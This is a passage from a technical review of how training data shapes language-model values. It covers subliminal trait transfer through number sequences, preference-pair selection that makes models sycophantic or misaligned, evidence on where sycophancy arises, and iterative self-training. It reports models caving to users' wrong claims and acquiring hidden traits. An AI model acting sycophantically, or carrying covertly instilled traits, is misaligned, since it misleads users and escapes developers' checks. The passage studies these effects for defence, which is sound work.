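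A model can also acquire a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
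3. A filter removes every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators, until 10,000 valid examples remain.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student, which is another copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student never receives the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats far more often than before. Other experiments have transferred more worrying traits, including misaligned behaviour and changed sentiment towards political figures.

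#### Why related models matter

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same model, and failed to find it between models with independent starting weights. Their explanation rests on those shared weights. A simplified calculation gives the idea. Suppose that the teacher has the student's weights plus a small change $\Delta_T$, which gave it the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the unrelated prompts with respect to its weights. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

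$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A small step towards the teacher's outputs on any prompts therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a similar link, in which the student uses many of the same weights for unrelated outputs and for the behaviour in question, so an update that changes one can also change the other. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear, because the overlap may be tiny. It also gives no reason to expect transfer to a model with different starting weights, where $\Delta_T$ has no particular meaning.

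In the cat experiment, a prompt changes the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers this case. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour towards a trait. They found that the cat prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a closely aligned vector from the numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated data, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

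On this account, the vector affects a model's preferences and, by accident, things like digits. The accidental effects differ from model to model, so another model can't recover the preference from them. The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the student mostly learned the preferences that a steering vector could produce in the original model (rank correlation 0.75). Subliminal learning didn't happen for the four animals where steering had no effect.

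#### How strict the requirement is

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires shared weights, using small base models whose training histories are public. The researchers trained thousands of students on numbers from biased teachers, and control students on numbers from unbiased ones. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and how large the rise typically was among those students.

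| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are well above chance. Transfer evidently doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is much weaker without them. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports substantially weaker transfer between different models.

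Part of the hidden signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any information in their order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaks at an intermediate number of added weights and disappears when they train the whole model. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained the whole of a 160-million-parameter model. Nief and colleagues also found that the student's system prompt has to match the one used in training. In one configuration, a student trained under Qwen's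 default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original rate was 8.9%. An evaluation that changes the system prompt could therefore miss a trait that users would encounter.

#### Hidden traits in preference pairs

Number sequences are an artificial case, but preference data can transmit traits in a similar way. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) scored existing preference pairs by how well they agreed with a prompt describing a trait, and kept the pairs that agreed most. Training on these subsets made models sycophantic or misaligned, even when a different model had done the scoring. A developer who filters preference data with a model could conceivably cause a milder version of this effect by accident.

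Hu and colleagues also offer a way to look for such traits, called SALVE, which searches for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to produce the training data. It first optimises a prompt made of numbers rather than words, then has the model put it into words, and keeps the wordings that fit the data best. When the data were numbers generated by teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced a readable prompt that named the right animal. SALVE also recovered the traits in the selected preference pairs.

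SALVE sometimes found a trait in data that didn't pass the trait on to the student, so a positive result is a reason for caution but doesn't reliably predict that the student will acquire the trait. The argument for why SALVE works also depends on the teacher's trait coming from a prompt. A trait that comes from the teacher's training instead, and that no short prompt describes well, may be harder to find.

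### Opinions in task data and neutral preferences

The most relevant evidence on stated values is the distillation experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which students picked up their teachers' leanings from answers to ordinary task questions. The teachers were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and two of the three students came from other families, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, so the transfer didn't depend on teacher and student being the same model. The transfer also extended to survey questions that the teachers' opinion training hadn't covered.

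How well the leaning transferred depended on how the teacher had learned it. Transfer was strongest when the teacher had gone through SFT and then group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, and weakest after SFT and DPO. Liu and colleagues had chosen teachers with similar agreement scores, so the teachers' stated opinions don't explain the difference. Tang and colleagues similarly found that teachers trained on first-person statements preferred the target animal more strongly than teachers trained on third-person statements, but passed the preference on less. Questioning a teacher about its values therefore doesn't show how much a student will inherit.

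This experiment has two limitations besides the sensitivity to option order noted earlier. The paired teachers had deliberately opposed leanings, so the gap is larger than it would be with ordinary teachers. MMLU also includes questions on moral disputes and foreign policy, so some of its answers involve opinion. Sycophancy can also pass from a teacher model to its student, as the next section describes.

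A small experiment with human preferences found no such transfer of opinion. The researchers used DPO to train four copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on about 600 preference pairs from a different country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). The pairs came from neutral conversations rated by people in that country. The researchers then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with the answers people in each country had given.

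No model reliably matched its own country better than the others. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the advantage for the model's own country was about +0.02 for the American and British models, −0.02 for the Mexican one and −0.03 for the Chilean one, and every confidence interval included zero. The models differed slightly in style. The American one used more colons and the British one more question marks, but a classifier told their outputs apart only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

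This result is weak evidence against transfer. Experiments that demonstrate subliminal learning usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), while this one used 600 per country and a single very small model. The Chilean and Mexican comparisons also used far fewer survey questions. In addition, people's choices between two responses may carry less information about them than a teacher model's own text carries about the teacher. A few hundred neutral ratings are therefore unlikely to have a large effect, but the result is little evidence about the effect of the hundreds of thousands of model-written pairs in a modern pipeline.

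### Predicting side effects before training

Training a separate model for every value and measuring its effects on all the others takes a lot of compute, so a way to forecast those effects with less compute would help. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) first measured the side effects directly. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and found enough existing preference data for 49 of them. For each of these 49, they trained four OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models, once with DPO on 4,000 pairs and once with SFT on synthetic examples. They tested every trained model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions.

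Let $a$ be the model's score on value $v_2$ before it trains on value $v_1$, and $a'$ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The side effect is

$$G(v_1,v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a}, & a' \ge a,\\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a}, & a' < a.\end{cases}$$

If training for honesty raises a model's privacy score from 0.60 to 0.70, $G$ is 0.25, because the increase is a quarter of the distance from 0.60 to 1. If the score falls to 0.45, $G$ is −0.25.

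The researchers then tried to predict $G$ from how similar two values are. Comparing the values' written descriptions barely helped, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods reached 0.45 by comparing the model's internal activations on responses that follow a value with those on responses that violate it. No measure of similarity could exceed about 0.89, because side effects aren't symmetric. For example, training for honesty may affect privacy more than training for privacy affects honesty.

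A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank order, so it can help a developer decide which values to test first but can't replace the tests. The result for descriptions is perhaps more useful in practice, since it suggests that a developer can't rely on the definitions of two values to judge whether training will link them.

The similarities were much the same in different models (average correlation 0.84), so a developer could probably compute them once on a convenient open model. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues also used activations to sort 266 values into four groups: relationships with users, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and honesty and professional conduct. These groups matched the measured side effects better than two earlier classifications did.

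None of these forecasts covers traits that a model picks up from its teacher. The available tools for those traits are SALVE and the steering test of Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, but researchers have tried both mainly on simple preferences such as a favourite animal.

### A test plan

The test should cover values that nobody meant to change. A reasonable selection includes the values whose activations are most similar to the target's, a few from each of the four groups above, and any that would do serious harm if they moved. Some measurements belong in every test whatever the target is:

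- refusals of both harmful and harmless requests
- factual accuracy, with and without a user who is upset or states a wrong belief
- validating and human-like language

The developer should choose which untargeted values to test before training. With 60 such values and a 5% threshold for significance, about three will seem to change by chance alone, so the developer should repeat the training with a different seed before acting on a surprising result. If users will receive the model with a system prompt, the test should measure the effects of the prompt and the training separately and together. The test should also include the system prompt used in training, because hidden traits may appear only with that prompt.

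Comparing teachers requires training on the same prompts with each teacher's responses. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) used this design to fine-tune two Llama models on answers from people, from a Llama model alone or from four different models. Training on answers from four models preserved more of the variety in the trained model's output than training on answers from one. They didn't measure values, but the design is suited to doing so. One teacher should come from the student's own family, where hidden transfer is strongest, and at least one from another family. All the teachers should receive the same instructions about the target value, and a control run should use responses written without those instructions.

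| Result for an untargeted value | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| It changes with every teacher, but not in the control run | Training for the target value |
| It changes with one teacher only | That teacher |
| It changes in the control run as well | The prompts, the teachers' ordinary habits or fine-tuning in general |
| It changes only under the system prompt used in training | A narrow effect tied to that prompt |

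If the target value itself causes the side effect, changing teachers won't help. The developer can add examples that show the value without the side effect, such as warm responses that firmly correct a mistake, and then repeat the test. If one teacher causes the side effect, the developer should have a different teacher answer the same prompts. Mixing several teachers might dilute a trait that only one of them has, but it would leave any trait they share.

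## Sycophancy: how training data produces it and what reduces it

A sycophantic model agrees with users, validates them or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The usual explanation is that people prefer responses that agree with them, and preference optimisation teaches models to produce those responses. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o over sycophancy in April 2025. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals.

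Other researchers have tested models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was already present before preference optimisation began. Which account is right determines whether a developer should fix the preference pairs or the SFT examples. Part of the disagreement comes from the tests.

### How researchers test for sycophancy

The simplest test is to challenge a correct answer. Blank and colleagues use 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in their study gets right. After the model answers, the user objects with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The score is the share of conversations in which the model abandons its correct answer. These messages don't suggest a different answer, but the researchers also tried six that do.

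*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three published benchmarks. SycEval presents mathematical and medical questions and a case for a particular wrong answer, with support that ranges from a bare assertion to an invented journal article. In a benchmark by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and beliefs and then asks for the model's opinion. A model that ignored the description would agree with the user about half the time, so the neutral score is 50%. The third benchmark, ELEPHANT, consists of requests for personal advice. A judge model records whether each response validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts a questionable framing of the problem. People who answered the open-ended questions validated the user 19% of the time, compared with 61% to 89% for the three finished models that Yang and colleagues tested.

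Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a judge model to assess the claim first, and counts agreement as inappropriate only if the claim needed correction. The judge matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 responses.

A further difficulty is that a model may keep its answer because it gives the user's opinion little weight, or because it was very sure to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two:

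$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} - \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(b)}.$$

Here $a$ is the model's own answer and $b$ is the answer the user suggests. $p_0$ and $p_s$ are the model's probabilities without and with the suggestion. The first logarithm is the model's firmness, and the model can switch to $b$ only if the push is at least that large. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested one 0.2 has a firmness of 1.1. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.03, the firmness is 3.4. A push of 2 would overturn the first answer but not the second. Models usually become firmer after pretraining, so a falling rate of changed answers doesn't show that a model now gives users' claims less weight.

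### When optimisation raises agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when training against a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt $x$ that expresses a false belief, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The closed-form solution given earlier multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a weight, $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by the average weight, $Z(x)$. The new rate of agreement is therefore the reference model's average of $A\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$. Subtracting the old rate gives

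$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A,\;e^{\,r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than the others. Agreement with a false belief therefore rises exactly when it correlates with the exponentiated reward among the reference model's own responses. (In the inverse notation of Shapira and colleagues, the weight is $e^{\beta r}$.)

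Suppose that 30% of the reference model's responses agree with the false belief and the rest correct it. If the average weight is 1.5 for agreeing responses and 1.0 for correcting ones, the share of agreeing responses after training is

$$\frac{0.30\times 1.5}{0.30\times 1.5 + 0.70\times 1.0} = \frac{0.45}{1.15} \approx 0.39.$$

The size of the increase depends as much on the starting rate as on the reward. With the same weights, a model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 1.5%. So even if preference optimisation causes the increase, pretraining and SFT affect its size by setting the starting rate.

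The exponential gives rare, very high rewards a large influence. Suppose every correcting response earns a reward of 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% earn 0 and 10%, perhaps the most charming ones, earn 4. The average reward is then 1 for correction and 0.4 for agreement. Agreement starts at 30% and falls to 29% with $\beta = 10$, but rises to 50% with $\beta = 1$. A developer who compared only average rewards would miss this, and a reward model that is harmless at one $\beta$ can cause sycophancy at a lower one.

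Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each of many factual questions, they had a model write 64 responses endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several ordinary responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the overall size remains uncertain because correction scored higher on most prompts.

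### Whether people and model judges prefer agreement

According to the theory, a reward model learns to favour agreement from pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in three datasets of human judgments. They scored how agreeable each response was, then took the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

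| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is for agreement with people who are right. The clearest exception is in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on responses to their own prompts. They often favour responses that endorse an invalid moral claim. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project designed to capture diverse values across five countries, slightly preferred responses that did not endorse such claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards are more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may share the misconception in the prompt. The difference between the two datasets is consistent with this conjecture,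 although they also differ in many other ways.

These results weaken the claim that human raters generally reward flattery. They don't rule out harm from the data, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on it. A model trained mostly on valid claims could learn to agree without learning to check whether the user is right.

In synthetic preference data the judge is often a model, and its instructions can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values that sound desirable but are likely to cause trouble, and had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony instructed the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using judges that emphasised either a value or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement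 averaged 39.9% when the judge emphasised the value, 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite, and 37.9% when it was neutral.

The difference had the same sign for all 20 values and grew during training, but it was small given that the values were selected to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, anyone who reads the social harmony criteria would spot the problem, so it seems well worth spending a few minutes reading a judge's instructions before training.

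### Pairs that pass on sycophancy without showing it

The strongest evidence that preference optimisation increases sycophancy comes from data whose chosen responses are not visibly sycophantic. Blank and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after each stage of post-training. The model abandoned correct answers in about 12% of conversations after supervised fine-tuning, 32% after direct preference optimisation and 33% after the final reinforcement learning stage.

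The DPO data barely covers this situation. Only 4% of its examples have more than one turn, and the researchers found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact. A judge model gave chosen and rejected responses almost the same score for agreement with the user. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Going by the visible agreement in these pairs, DPO should have made the model less sycophantic.

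Blank and colleagues explain the increase by who wrote the responses. Half of the main data, as described earlier, pairs chosen responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model abandons correct answers 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. Let $p_C$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that the teachers of the chosen and rejected responses give to a text. The label records only which teacher wrote which response, and the Bradley-Terry reward that predicts it best is

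$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}.$$

Training on this reward makes the student more likely to write whatever the chosen teacher writes more often than the rejected one, including things nobody intended to teach. Blank and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, measured as how often a model abandons a correct answer. They trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of teachers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$).

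The covariance theorem still holds, because any DPO-trained model is the optimum for the reward implied by its own probabilities. But a developer can't predict that reward by counting agreeable responses in the data. The derivation also covers only the training prompts, so it doesn't explain why a difference in how the teachers answer ordinary requests should affect how the trained model responds when a user objects.

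#### Sycophancy or size?

Larger teachers are often more sycophantic, so the students could be learning something else that comes with size. Testing three pairs of teachers, each in both directions, helps separate the explanations. The student started at 12.5% in every case.

| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
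| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and the student became more sycophantic when that model wrote the chosen responses. This supports the explanation by Blank and colleagues, but the last two rows don't. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B have nearly equal rates of sycophancy, yet the student's rate doubled when the larger model wrote the chosen responses and halved when the smaller one did. The teachers' sycophancy evidently helps predict the student's, but some other difference between large and small models also seems to matter.

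Swapping the labels on the original Qwen pair cut the rate at which the student gave way to bare objections to 0.6%, but it also lowered the student's MMLU accuracy from 56% to 39%, partly because a fifth of the responses contained no readable answer. The student still gave way 82% of the time when the user named a wrong answer, so a low rate on bare objections may only mean that a model repeats its previous answer.

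#### Other objectives and filtering

Six other contrastive objectives, including SimPO, produced rates of 32% to 44%, all at least as high as DPO's. The 44% came from a model that gave no readable answer in about half of its second turns, so it deserves little weight. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21%, so imitating those responses produces some of the sycophancy, but the contrast with the rejected responses adds more.

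Blank and colleagues used the model's internal activations to score how strongly each preference pair pushed towards sycophancy, but removing up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring pairs did not reduce it. The same method had earlier reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. The effect of dataset size may explain the difference. With randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen teachers, the student's sycophancy rate was 14% after 10,000 pairs, 27% after 50,000 and 31% after 75,000. If 75,000 random pairs produce nearly the whole effect, a much larger set still contains enough pairs to reproduce it after 60,000 are removed.

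Preference optimisation doesn't always raise the rate. For Tülu 3, where a GPT judge selected the pairs from many models' responses, the rate fell from 11% after SFT to 7% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues had the two Qwen teachers answer the same prompts and repeated the training, the rate rose to 27%. The algorithm and the prompts were the same, so the difference came from the responses.

### Evidence that sycophancy is there earlier

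Yang and colleagues ran their three benchmarks on every stage of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On ELEPHANT, SFT caused by far the largest change. The share of OLMo 3's responses that validated people seeking advice rose from 26% before SFT to 84% after, though many of the base model's responses were incoherent.

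The figure of 92% makes SFT's contribution look larger than it is, because it includes what pretraining had already supplied. It comes from the opinion benchmark, where Tülu 3 scored 72.1% before SFT, 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO. SFT added 12.7 points and DPO added 7.2, but the base model was already 22.1 points above the neutral score of 50%. For OLMo 3 on the same benchmark, the largest increase, 11.7 points, came from the final reinforcement learning stage rather than SFT or DPO, although that stage's rewards came from automatic checks rather than preferences.

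Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. For each model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were all SFT datasets.

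This part of the case is weaker. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so the average level in the data is a poor guide to the data's influence, and the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. The direction also probably represents more than sycophancy, since one of OLMo 3's highest-scoring datasets consists of math word problems about people such as a beef farmer. Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations raised its sycophancy by less than one point on a 100-point scale.

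Yang and colleagues point out that models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the SFT responses. If those models learned sycophancy from human or AI preferences, SFT could be passing it on to the student. Testing only the student's own training stages can't rule this out.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. Every base model already defers to a claim that appears alongside the question, and defers more when the claim comes from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models rarely drop an answer because the user objects, but every post-trained model does this more than its base model, even when both held the answer equally firmly. When the objection names another answer, most post-trained models give up firm answers about as readily as uncertain ones, which looks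 like compliance rather than a reasonable response to new evidence.

### How both sides can be right about OLMo 3

Both research groups tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after SFT, after DPO and in its final form, so readers can compare their results.

| Test | What the user does | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, 11 objections | Objects without naming an answer | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
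| Blank and colleagues, 6 objections | Names a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| SycEval | Argues for a wrong answer | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Opinion benchmark | Describes their beliefs | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Asks for personal advice | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The large increase after DPO appears only when the user objects without suggesting an alternative. When the user names a wrong answer, the SFT model already gives in almost every time, so DPO can't make this much worse. All of SycEval's rebuttals name a wrong answer, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Across the stages of OLMo 3, naming an answer removes the increase entirely, although Blank and colleagues argue that it doesn't affect their conclusions because models keep roughly the same order.

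SycEval also mixes the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues distinguish. Half of its claims come before the question, where base models already defer to them, and half come after the model has answered. This may be why base models score so high on it (78% for OLMo 3), although they rarely change their answers in response to a bare objection.

The format of the answers matters too. Blank and colleagues require a single letter and use fairly easy questions, while SycEval lets the model write at length and has a judge assess its answer. A model that must answer with one letter can't say that the user has a point but is mistaken, so the 97.5% may overstate what users would see in ordinary conversation.

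The averages combine changes in opposite directions. After DPO, OLMo 3 gave in more often on mathematics (47% to 54%) and less often on medicine (87% to 82%). When users described conduct that an online community had judged to be wrong, the model validated them more often (74% to 88%) but accepted their framing less often (88% to 70%). A developer could therefore report either an increase or a decrease in sycophancy, depending on which of these they measured.

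The two groups do agree on the direction of change. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO on all three of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, and accounts for three of the four increases they found. Tülu 3 became less sycophantic on both SycEval and the bare objections. SmolLM3 is harder to explain, because its SycEval score fell even though some of its preference data also pairs Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B. SFT seems to produce most of the validation and the readiness to accept a suggested answer. Preference pairs, depending on their source, can add a tendency to back down under a bare objection.

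### Remedies

#### An agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising on a given prompt is

$$\lambda^{*} = \max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. In the example above, with weights of 1.5 and 1.0 and $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.41. It divides the agreeing responses' weights by 1.5, which returns agreement from 39% to 30%. Of all the models that satisfy this limit, the result is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should preserve most of the other benefits.

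The penalty only prevents sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level. If the SFT model defers to the user 97.5% of the time when the user names a wrong answer, a model trained with this penalty may do so just as often. A larger penalty could lower the rate, but it would further weaken whatever else the reward encourages.

The method also needs a reliable way to identify false beliefs, or it would punish the model for agreeing with people who are right. It needs to detect agreement reliably too, because the model could learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out the objections. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with the penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to choose the best of several responses. DPO has no separate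 reward to subtract from, so developers who use it need to change the preference pairs instead.

#### Better-matched teachers

Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected responses from models that are similarly sycophantic, or having a judge select them from a large pool. The student's sycophancy rate rose to 21% after training on the half of OLMo 3's data judged by GPT-4.1, and to 38% after training on the half written by the two Qwen models. The results of changing the teachers on Tülu 3's prompts also support this recommendation.

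Matching the teachers' rates of sycophancy doesn't guarantee that the student's rate won't rise, as the pairing of Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-4B shows, so a developer should also test a student before committing to a pair of teachers. The test has to be fairly large. At 10,000 preference pairs, the student's rate had risen by less than two points, which could easily be mistaken for noise, and the full effect took about 75,000. A wide gap between teachers also makes this kind of data useful for improving ability, so matching them closely may limit that improvement in ways that MMLU scores don't show.

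#### Counter-examples

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed fine-tuning models on synthetic examples in which the correct answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), this method cut a small SmolLM model's sycophancy from 24% to 1% on 100 test questions, with no loss of accuracy. The test questions came from the same source as the training data, so the result shows that the model learned the task but doesn't show that it became less sycophantic in general. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compares several remedies on two Gemma 2 models, and the results for synthetic data vary widely between tests and between the two model sizes.

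Training examples have to include users who are wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training on arithmetic problems in which the user proposes the right answer and the assistant confirms it. Each example is accurate, yet the model learns to confirm wrong answers too. Ordinary instruction data may have a mild form of this fault if most users in it are right.

Preference data that mostly rewards disagreement teaches a model to contradict users even when they are right. To avoid this, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) builds two preference pairs from each trivia question, one in which the user believes a wrong answer and one in which the user believes the right one. The model can't do well on both by always agreeing or always disagreeing. Examples in which the user objects to the assistant's answer should be balanced too, with the assistant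 defending a correct answer in half of them and admitting a real mistake in the other half.

Tests need the same balance, because a model that abandons fewer correct answers may have better judgment or may just be more stubborn. SycEval measures both how often a rebuttal leads a model to abandon a correct answer and how often it leads a model from a wrong answer to the right one. After DPO, Tülu 3 gave up correct answers less often (51% to 45%) and accepted valid corrections more often (70% to 79%), so it had become better at telling valid rebuttals from invalid ones. OLMo 3 got worse on both measures.

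Where to put the counter-examples depends on the behaviour. If the model gives way when a user suggests a wrong answer, or validates everyone who asks for advice, the problem is probably already present after SFT, and the counter-examples belong in the SFT data. If the model starts backing down after preference optimisation when users object without giving a reason, changing the teachers is the more direct remedy.

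The final test should include any information about users that the model will have in deployment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with a short profile of the user placed before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A model that passes a sycophancy test with anonymous users may therefore do worse in a product that stores information about them.

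## Training repeatedly on a model's own outputs

The experiments described so far trained each student only once. In practice, models write and judge training data for their successors, as Claude does at Anthropic, so a value can pass through many rounds of training. If each round strengthened it slightly, a lean too small to notice in one model could be large a few versions later. Results differ on how often this happens, and it depends largely on where each round starts and whether the original model already had the lean.

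### The loop and its two variants

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran the most thorough test. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train an initial model $M_0$ on a small set of examples that show a trait. The result is the seed model.
2. Have the latest model respond to a set of prompts.
3. Build a training set from the responses. SFT needs only the responses, but DPO also needs a rejected response for each prompt.
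4. Train the next model on this set.
5. Measure the trait and return to step 2.

Step 4 can start from either of two places. If $D_j$ is the dataset that model $M_{j-1}$ generated, the next model is

$$M_j = \text{Train}(M_0, D_j)\ \text{(restarting)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad M_j = \text{Train}(M_{j-1}, D_j)\ \text{(continuing)}.$$

When each round of training restarts from the original model, only the data can pass changes from one round to the next. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) restart each round in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* to separate the effect of the data from changes that build up in the weights. If each round instead continues from the latest weights, both can affect the result.

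### Seven seeded traits

Roe and colleagues found that training a model on its own outputs is mostly idempotent (an operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect). They tested seven traits: mystical "bliss", a superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which here meant giving harmful advice, such as to put a whole bonus into one start-up. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence.

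With $s(M)$ as the trait score, a run counts as amplification if

$$\max_{j\ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \ge 15.$$

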